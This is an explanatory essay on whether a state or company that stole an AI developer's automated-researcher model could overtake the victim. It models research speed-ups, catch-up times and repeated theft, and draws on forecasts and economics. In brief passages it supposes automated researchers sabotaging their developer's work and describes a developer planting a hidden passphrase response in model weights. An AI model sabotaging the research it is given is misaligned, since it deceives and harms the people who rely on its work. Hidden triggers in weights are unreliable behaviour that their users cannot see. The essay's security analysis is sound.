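# Could a thief overtake an AI developer with its own stolen automated researchers?

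## What would be stolen, and why it might matter more than other thefts

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend enormous sums producing weights and keep those of their best models secret. Anyone with a copy and enough computer chips could run the model without the company's permission. One long-standing fear is that a thief would remove the model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons work. A newer fear concerns models that can do AI research. A thief could use such a model to build a better one, and some analysts fear that the thief might then catch up with the company it robbed, or even overtake it.

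### The file and the chips

A language model is a very large mathematical function that combines input text with a huge store of fixed numbers, called weights, to predict the next piece of text. Training sets the weights. Chips process vast amounts of text and practice problems, adjusting each number slightly to correct errors in the model's output. Training a leading model takes months and tens of thousands of chips, but the finished weights are stored in a file that takes little effort to copy.

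Inference means running the finished model to get answers or work from it. A single answer takes very little computing power compared with training, but a company that serves millions of customers, or runs thousands of copies of a model as research staff, needs many chips for inference too. This computing power is usually called compute, and analysts often measure it in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A thief who copies the weights gets none of the victim's compute and needs its own chips, while the victim keeps both its chips and the model.

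### What an automated researcher does all day

An automated researcher is an AI model that can do much or all of the work of a human AI researcher or engineer. Suppose a developer wants its next model to learn more from the same amount of compute. The automated researcher reads the results of earlier experiments, thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, and starts a small training run to test it. It looks for the bug if the run crashes, and otherwise decides whether the idea is worth testing at a larger scale. Then it begins again. Most ideas fail, so the developer needs many small runs, which use up compute. The developer can have thousands of copies doing this at once, including overnight.

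Fast coding alone does not make an automated researcher. Thomas Kwa, discussing Anthropic's figures for the code its staff produce, notes that if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much faster coding can add. If coding took half of a researcher's day and nothing else sped up, instant coding would at most double the output. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays did much to spread the idea of automated AI research, accepted a version of this point. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, a digest of those essays, he expected the hardest tasks to delay full automation by only a few years.

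The strongest kind of automated researcher is the "superhuman AI researcher." *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Models well short of that can still speed up research a good deal.

### The research multiplier

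The research multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. A baseline month is the progress a leading developer would make in one month with no AI help. With a multiplier of 3, one calendar month yields three baseline months of progress.

The multiplier applies to algorithmic work, meaning better model designs, training methods and data, but not to the supply of chips. A developer with a multiplier of 3 still receives only one month's chips each month, so its models do not improve three times as fast. If algorithms and added compute had each contributed half of the progress, tripling the algorithmic half would double the overall rate (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2).

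Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, applies this reasoning in reverse in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the algorithmic gains that get more out of each chip. If overall progress doubles and compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic gains must be arriving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the exact size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are unknown.

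The next step concerns the researchers themselves. They need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that their labour and their experiment compute matter about equally, in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas model:

research speed ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute held fixed, doubling or tripling research speed takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra then adjusts for each new gain taking more work than the last, because the easy ideas go first, and estimates a labour speed-up of maybe 10. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put theirs at about 12. A company can therefore correctly report, for the same month, that its staff work ten times faster and that its models improve twice as fast.

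A research multiplier depends on the weights and on how much compute their holder can give to experiments and to running copies of the model. In Cotra's formula, research speed scales with the square root of experiment compute, so a thief with the same AI labour as its victim but a quarter of the experiment compute would do research at half the victim's speed.

### Why this theft differs from stealing a chatbot

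A stolen chatbot is worth less than one might think. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee argues that a thief could not make much money by selling access to one. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to undercut OpenAI, and the developer could release a better model. The thief would also not learn much from the weights about how to build the next model, since they reveal little beyond the architecture. And if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind the best secret ones, a stolen model would soon lose its advantage.

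A stolen automated researcher also goes out of date, but until then it can help build its own successor, which a stolen chatbot or aircraft design can't do. Suppose it gives its new owner a multiplier of 3 for four months. The owner gets twelve baseline months of research instead of four. If that research produces a better automated researcher, the multiplier rises, and the next four months bring more than twelve.

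The best-known version of this worry appears in *lock down the labs*, the chapter on security at AI companies in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would not help China much, but feared the theft of automated researchers "on the cusp of an intelligence explosion", the point at which AI research done by AI becomes self-reinforcing. China could then automate its own research immediately, even if it had been far behind, and any American lead "would vanish".

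That passage alone describes a thief who only catches up. To argue that the thief could get ahead, Aschenbrenner adds two premises: China might build power plants and data centres faster than the United States can, and it might race ahead without the caution that would slow an American project. If so, having equally good models "might be enough" for China to win. But Aschenbrenner also accepts that the United States could still finish narrowly first, and much of Aschenbrenner's alarm is about that outcome. In Aschenbrenner's view, a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very capable AI safe, but one or two months would not.

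Banerjee goes further, imagining that OpenAI is using an unreleased model, "GPT-8", that makes its research five times faster. Banerjee argues that an attacker who stole it could speed up its own research fivefold, making it "dramatically easier" for a lagging country to leapfrog. This is the plainest statement of the overtaking worry, but it has very little support, and Banerjee says the post was written hastily, in about an hour. Banerjee assumes that the thief gets the whole fivefold gain, whatever chips it has, and doesn't consider that the victim still has GPT-8 and is still working five times faster. The argument is a sound enough reason to expect a thief to gain on developers that have no such model, but an incomplete reason to expect it to pass the developer it robbed.

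### How much AI speeds up AI research in late 2026

The automated researcher was a forecast when Aschenbrenner wrote, but part of it now exists. The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave outside evaluators unusual access to its internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

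The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which research often lacks. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

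Anthropic's estimates are slightly lower than METR's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in early autumn, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anthropic's public risk report in August had described the gain from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling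 prospective investors, in a filing that Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's findings that AI now makes overall progress at Anthropic, including gains from chips, about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been historically. If algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of that progress, the research multiplier is between 2 and 2.4. So Banerjee's fivefold model does not yet exist, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The forecasters do not expect the gap to last. The present pace is five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario that some of them published in 2025 and that includes a theft of weights. Less than three months before the update, even their most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at under 4%. All of them now think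 that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They add that if a company trains one soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights.

A thief would therefore want the model that a company uses internally, which may be well ahead of the one it sells. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. That argument no longer holds when the internal models are included.

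### Who might steal a model, and whether anyone has

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international panel of experts, reported no known cases as of December 2025. In early December 2026, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, still described such a theft as something that might happen. It covers security assessments that found OpenAI and Anthropic insufficiently protected against sophisticated state-backed attacks. There are confirmed cases involving less than a model's weights. In 2024 the US Attorney General announced the arrest of a Chinese national over the theft of AI code from Google, a case that Situational Awareness mentions. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that American agencies also accuse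 China-based companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones and doesn't require stealing weights.

The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has taken place. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet because, as Banerjee points out, exposure would harm it diplomatically and the victim would probably tighten its security. A thief who used the model only for internal research would also be much harder to notice than one who sold it.

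Most versions of the worry involve theft by China, because it has strong AI companies, a large but constrained supply of chips, and intelligence services with a long record of industrial espionage. A rival company could also gain. Anthropic justified the redactions to METR by saying that the missing details "could accelerate other AI developers", and a working automated researcher would presumably accelerate them more than a few details about one. A company would have the staff and chips to use the model immediately, but it would have to fear courts and regulators.

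Situational Awareness also names Russia, Iran and North Korea, which have capable hackers but small AI industries. A state without a serious AI project could not do much frontier research with a stolen researcher, because it would lack chips and experienced staff, but it could sell the weights. Banerjee imagines a price of $100 million or more, but doubts the weights would be worth that much, and assumes that only countries already in the AI race would buy them. In that case, the buyer is the one that might overtake the developer, even if it did not carry out the theft itself.

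## Catching up and overtaking are different things

A thief that gains on its victim may narrow the gap but stay behind, catch up without overtaking, overtake temporarily, or overtake for good. Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the American lead vanishes, only requires the thief to catch up, while Banerjee's, in which a country leapfrogs its rival, requires it to overtake.

Overtaking here means that the thief ends up with a more capable model than the victim's best, including any the victim has not released. Public rankings can mislead on this point because they compare released models. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers can lose first place in public and still be ahead. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), which summarizes a yearly report from Stanford University's AI institute, notes that American and Chinese models have swapped places at the top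 of these rankings several times since early 2025. In February of that year DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, briefly matched the best released American model.

### Theft alone cannot put the thief ahead

A thief can catch up with an AI developer by stealing its best model, but to overtake the developer it has to build a better model itself, because it can't steal one that doesn't exist yet. At the moment of copying, both hold the same best model. The developer then carries on with its research while the thief gets the model running on its own chips, so the thief soon falls behind again. A thief that came back for every new model would have the same problem each time.

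Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, reaches a similar conclusion about companies with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. Such a company can try to invent better methods faster than the leaders, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI thinks only the first gives it a chance of overtaking, and the other two mainly help it catch up. Catching up still has some value for a company that hopes to overtake later, because it narrows the gap.

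The economist Li Gan puts the same idea into a formula. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries, one of which is behind. The follower moves forward partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion helps a follower a lot when it is far behind, helps less as the gap closes, and stops when the two are level, because there is nothing left to copy. Gan chose the numbers to fit a scenario, so they are illustrative, not measured. With these numbers, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Even if the leader stopped work completely, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it would cover the last stretch mostly with its own much slower research.

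In one scenario from *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, a forum thread, a "fast follower" takes a rival's GPT-8, uses it to train GPT-9, and takes the lead after spending far less on research. This works only if the company that made GPT-8 has not trained its own GPT-9 by then, despite having had GPT-8 first.

### How long it takes to pass

Let D be the number of baseline months by which the thief trails once the stolen model is running. Let T and V be the speeds of the thief and the victim, in baseline months of progress per calendar month. These speeds cover everything that improves a model, including new chips as well as AI help with research. After t calendar months the victim has moved V × t further on and the thief T × t, so:

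gap = D + (V × t) − (T × t)

The gap reaches zero after D/(T − V) months, and from then on the thief is ahead. If T is no greater than V, the thief never catches up.

Suppose the victim moves at speed 5, and the thief spends two months installing the stolen model and makes no other useful progress in that time. The victim gains 5 × 2 = 10 baseline months, so D is 10. What happens next depends on the thief's speed:

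| Thief's speed | Gap four months after installation | Time until the thief draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 20 baseline months | never |
| 5 | 10 baseline months | never |
| 6 | 6 baseline months | ten months |
| 7.5 | none | four months |

A thief at speed 6 is 20% faster than its victim but still needs ten months to catch up. In that time the victim makes 50 baseline months of progress, more than four years of work at the old pace. Many things could change either side's speed during those months. A thief at speed 2.5, perhaps because it has only a quarter of the victim's experiment compute, falls further behind, and the gap doubles in the first four months after it installs the model.

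A quicker installation lets a faster thief catch up sooner. If it took one month, D would be 5, and the thief at speed 6 would catch up after five months. A thief slower than the developer can't overtake it, however quick the installation. At Anthropic's present estimated pace of about 1.7, a two-month installation would set the thief back only 3.4 baseline months.

Most of the argument about overtaking therefore depends on whether T exceeds V. The victim still has the model, so the thief needs some other advantage, such as more chips or a victim that holds back.

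Being faster may not be enough either, if the race has an end. Suppose the first to reach some level of AI wins, and the victim is 30 baseline months short of it when the thief finishes installing the stolen model. At speed 5, the victim gets there in six months. A thief at speed 7.5 overtakes the victim with two months to spare, but a thief at speed 6 is still behind when the race ends. In Gan's model, too, a faster follower can run out of time before it overtakes its rival.

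Gan also gives an example in which the follower passes the leader only temporarily. The leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues. The follower passes the leader after twelve months and stays ahead for at least two years, but the leader, once it restarts, is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's compute kept growing during the pause, and the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. A temporary lead might still be enough if the follower could use its better model to gain, for example, a lasting military advantage.

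If the thief keeps copying after the first theft, through spies or distillation, then in Gan's formula a slower thief's gap would level off instead of continuing to grow. It would settle at (V − T)/δ, the point where copying makes up as much ground each month as slower research loses. Here T covers only the thief's own research. If copying closed a tenth of the gap each month, close to Gan's figure, a thief at speed 4 would settle 10 baseline months behind a victim at speed 5, and a thief at speed 2.5 would settle 25 months behind. Steady copying can keep a weak thief within reach of its victim for as long as the copying lasts, but it can't put the thief ahead.

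### Calendar leads when progress is fast

People usually state leads in AI in calendar months, but how much progress a lead represents depends on how fast research is moving. At five times the baseline speed, a two-month lead equals ten months of baseline progress.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, built on this observation to argue that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI advanced gradually. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to take over the world. Many people had thought that gradual progress ruled this out because rivals would always be close behind. Kokotajlo accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then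 argued that at several points since industrialisation, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years should be enough, or 0.3 years if it were 100 times faster.

England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought an AI company would guard its secrets better. A whole economy leaks more than one company does, and leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with everything else, because they would still involve people working in the same sorts of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. A leading project could use everyone's published discoveries while keeping its own secret, so it could pull further ahead without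 out-inventing the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage this way at 30% or more.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). The original essay had mixed up leads measured in hoarded ideas with leads measured in clock time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the project's lead is one year. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas give a lead of about five weeks. To keep a one-year lead, the project would need ten times as many hoarded ideas.

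Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind at the top. This represents projects that each rely entirely on their own ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in seconds. Keeping a three-year lead through such acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

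Kokotajlo still believed that a short lead counts for more when progress is fast, but the argument that a leader could easily keep the same lead in calendar time had failed. Kokotajlo thought slow leaks would help the leader, but perhaps not enough. When a reader asked whether the power to take over might depend on the lead in ideas rather than on clock time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called the original model "a bit janky".

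Installation probably won't speed up as much as research does, since it involves moving hardware and people, so a two-month installation puts the thief further behind as the victim's research gets faster. A shrinking calendar gap also does not show that the thief is gaining. If a thief is 10 baseline months behind and both sides accelerate from speed 5 to speed 10, the victim's lead falls from two calendar months to one, but the thief is still 10 baseline months behind.

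The word "behind" can also mislead. In the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous author scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In the example above, the victim was at the stolen model's level two months ago. A thief at speed 2.5 will need four months to reach the victim's current level, and the victim will have advanced another 20 baseline months by then. People usually mean the first figure when they talk about a gap, partly because it doesn't require a forecast, but it makes a slow thief look closer than the second figure does.

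### Passing by luck

The analysis so far, in which the slower side always loses, is too simple because research involves luck. A slower thief could stumble on something that its victim has missed.

Suppose that progress comes in equal-sized breakthroughs that arrive at random, and that the thief is one behind. The thief needs one breakthrough to catch up and another to overtake. If the two sides are equally fast, each breakthrough is equally likely to go to either, so the thief makes the next two with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A thief half as fast as the victim makes one in three breakthroughs on average, so its chance of making the next two is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

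These figures only cover passing straight away. The thief could also pass later, for example by losing the next breakthrough and then making three in a row. In an endless race, a half-speed thief that starts one breakthrough behind has a 1/4 chance of being ahead at some point, but it would certainly fall behind again. An equally fast thief would be certain to get ahead eventually and then to lose its lead. A lead gained by this kind of luck is temporary unless the race stops while the thief is in front.

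The thief's chance of overtaking depends heavily on how big the breakthroughs are. If the victim's lead of 10 baseline months is a single breakthrough, a thief working at half the victim's speed has a 1/4 chance of getting ahead at some point. If the lead consists of ten small breakthroughs, the thief must gain eleven on the victim to get ahead, and its chance falls to (1/2)¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000. Luck averages out over many small breakthroughs, so the outcome depends mostly on speed.

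A lucky breakthrough could let a slower thief overtake the developer, but the thief would be unwise to count on one. Epoch AI doesn't expect companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute to compete at the frontier, though it says that large algorithmic breakthroughs could change this. Its example is reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, released the first of these, and several rivals followed within months. Automated researchers that run thousands of small experiments would presumably find many modest improvements and an occasional large one, so their progress would depend less on luck.

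### What economists found about patent races

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s, when they asked why a firm losing a patent race would keep spending money on it. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that this depends on whether the firm can leapfrog the leader, which they defined as getting ahead in accumulated knowledge. A firm that happens to make the discovery first while still behind in knowledge has not leapfrogged.

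In their simplest model, a firm's chance of success depends only on how long it has been doing research, and neither firm can speed up. The firm that started later can still win by luck, but it can never become the favourite. If the patent isn't valuable enough to pay for two research programmes, the later firm gives up at once, even if it started only a day after its rival.

Leapfrogging becomes possible when research has stages. A firm with less experience may complete the first stage before its rival and then have the better chance of finishing the second. The original leader may then be the one to give up. The AI breakthroughs described above are a little like these stages, since whoever makes one can build on it.

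Secrecy also makes leapfrogging possible. In another of their models, each firm learns what its rival has done only after a delay. Each period, a firm can take one step, or pay more to take two. A leader who is one step ahead will sometimes take only one, and a follower who takes two can then catch up before the leader finds out. A follower two or more steps behind drops out. With a shorter delay, a smaller lead is enough to make the follower drop out.

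A secret theft is much like this. It moves the thief from so far behind that there is little point in competing to a position where an all-out effort might be worthwhile. The victim may not know that it has a close rival, and so may work more slowly than it would if it knew. But the follower in the patent model catches up only because the leader is not working at full speed, so a thief could not catch up in this way with a victim that already was.

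The comparison with a patent race has limits. A patent race has one prize and a clear end, and firms drop out when the expected profit no longer covers the cost. A government that feared a rival's AI might keep going long after a company would have stopped.

### Where the simple model breaks down

The formula D/(T − V) assumes constant speeds. But a better model speeds up the research of whoever has it, which tends to widen a lead, and speeds also change as each side adds chips. A thief that is slower than the developer on the day of the theft could be faster a year later, and one that starts out faster could lose that advantage before catching up.

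The formula also puts capability on a single scale. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used data from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They found that developers improve more in the categories where they lag but keep their own particular strengths. A thief might pass its victim in mathematics and still trail in programming, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it had overtaken. In a race between automated researchers, the abilities that matter most are the ones that speed up further research, and a thief that trailed in those would have trouble keeping a lead in everything else.

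If the thief builds something better, the victim can try to copy it in turn, by distillation if the thief sells access or by reading the thief's papers if it publishes any. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies already learn from the work of poorer ones in this way. To stay ahead, the thief would have to keep its discoveries secret from a victim with good reason to look for them.

Finally, the formula includes only two competitors, while the real race has several. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives LM Arena scores for six leading developers in March 2026, running from 1,503 for Anthropic through xAI, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to 1,424 for DeepSeek. A gap of 79 points means that voters would prefer the top model's answer to the sixth's only about 61% of the time. With scores this close, a thief could overtake the developer it robbed and still be behind a third company.

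## The argument that both sides are sped up equally

A thief that steals an automated researcher can speed up its research a great deal, but the victim already has the same model and has already sped up. This is the strongest general reason to doubt that the thief would get ahead. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The victim keeps its own copy of the model.
2. The same model multiplies both sides' research speed by the same amount.
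3. The victim starts ahead, because it carries on working while the thief installs the model.
4. Therefore the thief never passes the victim.

This argument, symmetric acceleration for short, also depends on the rarely stated premise that the thief would be no faster than the victim if neither had AI help. Multiplying both speeds by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose that without AI the thief would move at speed 1.2 and the victim at speed 1. A multiplier of 5 turns these into 6 and 5, so the thief eventually overtakes the victim. Before the theft, the thief was moving at 1.2 and the victim at 5, so comparing their speeds would not have revealed the thief's advantage. The thief already had that advantage but needed the stolen model to use it.

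### Who makes the argument

Most people who write about weight theft worry that the victim will lose its lead, so they seldom ask whether the thief would take it. In the forum post *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt comes close to arguing that theft speeds up both sides equally. Greenblatt expects American companies to have poor security if powerful AI arrives soon, and China to steal their key models, including ones that can fully replace human experts. The two countries would then be roughly equal, apart from their compute and perhaps how well they use the models. On this view, a thief with more compute might still overtake the victim, but the stolen model would not be the reason.

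Others describe the result of a theft as rough parity. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen models could bring China "long-term technological parity" with the United States. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post summarizing that scenario, China steals the leading American model and maintains "near-parity". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no country is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the others, since competitors could keep catching up by stealing. None of these is much evidence against overtaking, because the writers were answering other questions.

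Gan proves a more exact result for the model of two rival countries described earlier. If the leader advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, the follower never overtakes the leader, however much the follower copies. The proof does not show which side would be faster after a theft, but the premises of symmetric acceleration are supposed to.

### If the victim loses the use of its model

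The victim normally keeps its model but could lose the ability to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state afraid of losing the AI race might turn to sabotage or missile strikes, either of which could halt work at a data centre almost instantly. A government might also order the victim to stop.

Even a slow thief could overtake a victim that had stopped completely. A thief that was 10 baseline months behind and moving at 2.5 times the baseline speed would catch up in four months. But an attack would have to keep most of the victim's data centres offline for that long, and an attack on that scale might start a war.

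The victim's government could also attack the thief. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has the United States respond to the theft with cyberattacks on the Chinese project, which do no serious immediate damage. One author later explained that the team had assumed sabotage by the two sides would roughly cancel out, but was quite unsure about this. If attacking were much easier than defending, both projects might slow down a lot, which would delay the race without obviously favouring the thief.

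### Why the same model can give different speeds

The premise that both sides get the same multiplier is much weaker. Gan's model assumes a square-root rule for compute much like Cotra's, and combines it with how productive the current AI model makes research:

pace = productivity × √(research compute)

For a thief and a victim with the same model, productivity is the same and cancels out:

thief's pace ÷ victim's pace = √(thief's research compute ÷ victim's research compute)

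This ratio is the same whether the model speeds up research twofold or fiftyfold. If both sides had equal research compute, they would move at the same pace, and the victim would keep whatever lead it had when the thief finished installing the model.

Equal productivity is also the best the thief can expect, and it lasts only until the victim improves its model. In *AI 2027*, the stolen model, Agent-2, triples the pace of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, the fictional American company that built it. A month after the theft, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which raises the speedup to fourfold. To keep pace, a thief still using Agent-2 would then have to make progress a third faster than OpenBrain, apart from the AI's contribution. Under the square-root rule, this would take about 1.8 times OpenBrain's research compute.

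Besides compute, Greenblatt lists two possible differences between the sides: the time a thief needs to adapt to a stolen model and how well it uses the model afterwards. Greenblatt thinks compute matters most, partly because the AI can help with the other two. The victim's staff have worked with the model for months and have code built around it. A thief has to find or write its own code, so at first it would probably get less out of the same weights.

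The two sides may also trust the model to different degrees. A victim worried that its automated researchers might sabotage their work could restrict what they do, while a less careful thief might let them do anything. But a thief also has reason to be careful, since it can't be sure what it has stolen. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase, so that the developer could recognize the model if a thief released it. A thief might reasonably wonder what else was hidden in the weights before letting the model rewrite its own training code.

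The Soviet Union had a similar problem with stolen plans for the atomic bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of spying on the Manhattan Project, two spies supplied the American plutonium bomb design, which reassured the Soviets that it was not disinformation planted by the FBI. A thief with one copy of a model has no second source to compare it with. The thief can still run the model to see what it does, but that would not rule out a well-hidden trap.

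### If the thief takes the newest model

The victim's head start depends partly on which model the thief steals. Suppose the victim's best internal model is three months ahead of the one it sells. If its research runs at speed 5, those three months equal 15 baseline months. A thief that took two months to install the released model would begin 25 baseline months behind, compared with 10 if it had stolen the internal one. A thief running at speed 7.5 would then catch up after ten months with the released model, or four with the internal one. Stealing the newest model therefore helps a thief that is faster than the victim catch up sooner, but it can't help a slower thief overtake.

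A thief would have other reasons to prefer an unreleased model. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders could not try at the time. China would have had to steal the model to find out what it could do. A rival can learn a good deal about a released model by paying for access.

Even a developer's newest finished model is behind its latest work, because the developer normally has a successor in training and has already paid for some of the chips, data and experiments. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously and updates its weights every day, so a stolen copy is out of date within a day. After the theft, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies produce training data and another two update the weights. The thief has none of these data centres. It could steal a half-trained successor too, but it would have to finish the training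 on its own chips while the victim was already doing the same.

### Two sets of methods against one

Even if both sides are sped up equally, a thief that takes the victim's research methods along with the weights has one advantage, because it knows both sides' methods while the victim knows only its own. A thief that was already a strong developer might have discovered something the victim missed.

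Such a discovery could help in two ways. The first is a one-off gain from adding it to the stolen model. Suppose the thief takes four months to install the model and train an improved version, while the victim moves at five times the baseline speed. The victim gains 20 baseline months, so the discovery would have to be worth more than that to put the thief ahead. At Anthropic's present estimated pace of about 1.7 times the baseline, the victim would gain only 6.8 baseline months, and a discovery worth seven would be enough. The thief would then be ahead, and would stay ahead if both sides continued at the same speed.

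This is an exception to the argument, and it is most likely to matter if the theft comes early, before AI has sped up research much. It also requires the thief to be a close rival with an important secret, because a developer far behind the frontier probably has few discoveries that the victim would want.

The other benefit is a lasting increase in speed. Kokotajlo's review of *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* contains a toy model in which a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose there are 800 public ideas, the victim has 150 secret ones and the thief has 50 different secret ones. Before the theft, the victim can use 950 ideas and the thief 850. If the thief steals all the victim's secrets, it can use 1,000 and becomes about 5% faster than the victim. But if the victim is moving at five times the baseline speed and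 the thief is behind by 10 months of progress at that baseline, the thief would still need about 38 months to catch up. The victim would probably have rediscovered many of the thief's 50 ideas by then.

These numbers are invented and may favor the thief too much. A thief that took only the weights would miss most of the methods, although Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal a company's weights has probably stolen many of its secrets too. The victim may also learn the thief's own methods. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an essay defending the assumptions of AI 2027, argues that companies and countries constantly take one another's algorithmic advances by reading rivals' papers, questioning their models and hiring away their researchers. If China learns American methods this way and the United States learns Chinese ones, the thief will have few methods that the victim lacks.

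Methods from different developers may also be hard to combine. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says Stalin chose to follow the American route to the bomb as closely as possible because it seemed the fastest and most reliable. Spies had supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material. The study concludes that the stolen material probably sped up the Soviet programme, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it. A thief in a hurry might also copy the victim's methods whole and leave its own discoveries unused.

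### Stealing again

A thief that falls behind after one theft could steal the next model too, but would fall behind again while installing it. The thief's own research since the last theft may also be wasted if the newly stolen model is better than anything the thief has built.

This affects when a thief should steal. Suppose the race ends after 24 months, the victim moves at speed 5 throughout, and installation always takes two months in which the thief makes no other progress. The table shows where the thief finishes if the stolen model lets it move at speed 2.5 or 7.5:

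| When the thief steals | Thief at speed 2.5 | Thief at speed 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start only | 65 baseline months behind | 45 baseline months ahead |
| After a year only | 35 behind | 15 ahead |
| At the start and after a year | 35 behind | no reason to steal again |

A thief slower than its victim should wait, because a later theft closes a bigger gap and leaves the victim less time to open a new one. If it steals twice, the second theft puts it exactly where it would have been without the first. A faster thief should steal early, since it needs time to use its extra speed. After a year it would be ahead and have no use for the victim's model. So the thieves with the most reason to wait or to keep stealing are the least able to overtake their victims.

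Waiting is risky because the victim may improve its security. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders consider in mid-2026 whether to steal Agent-1 immediately, which could speed up their research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better model. They think they may get only one chance, since OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. They wait, and steal Agent-2 the following February. Banerjee also says a thief might have only one chance, but would not be surprised if it had many.

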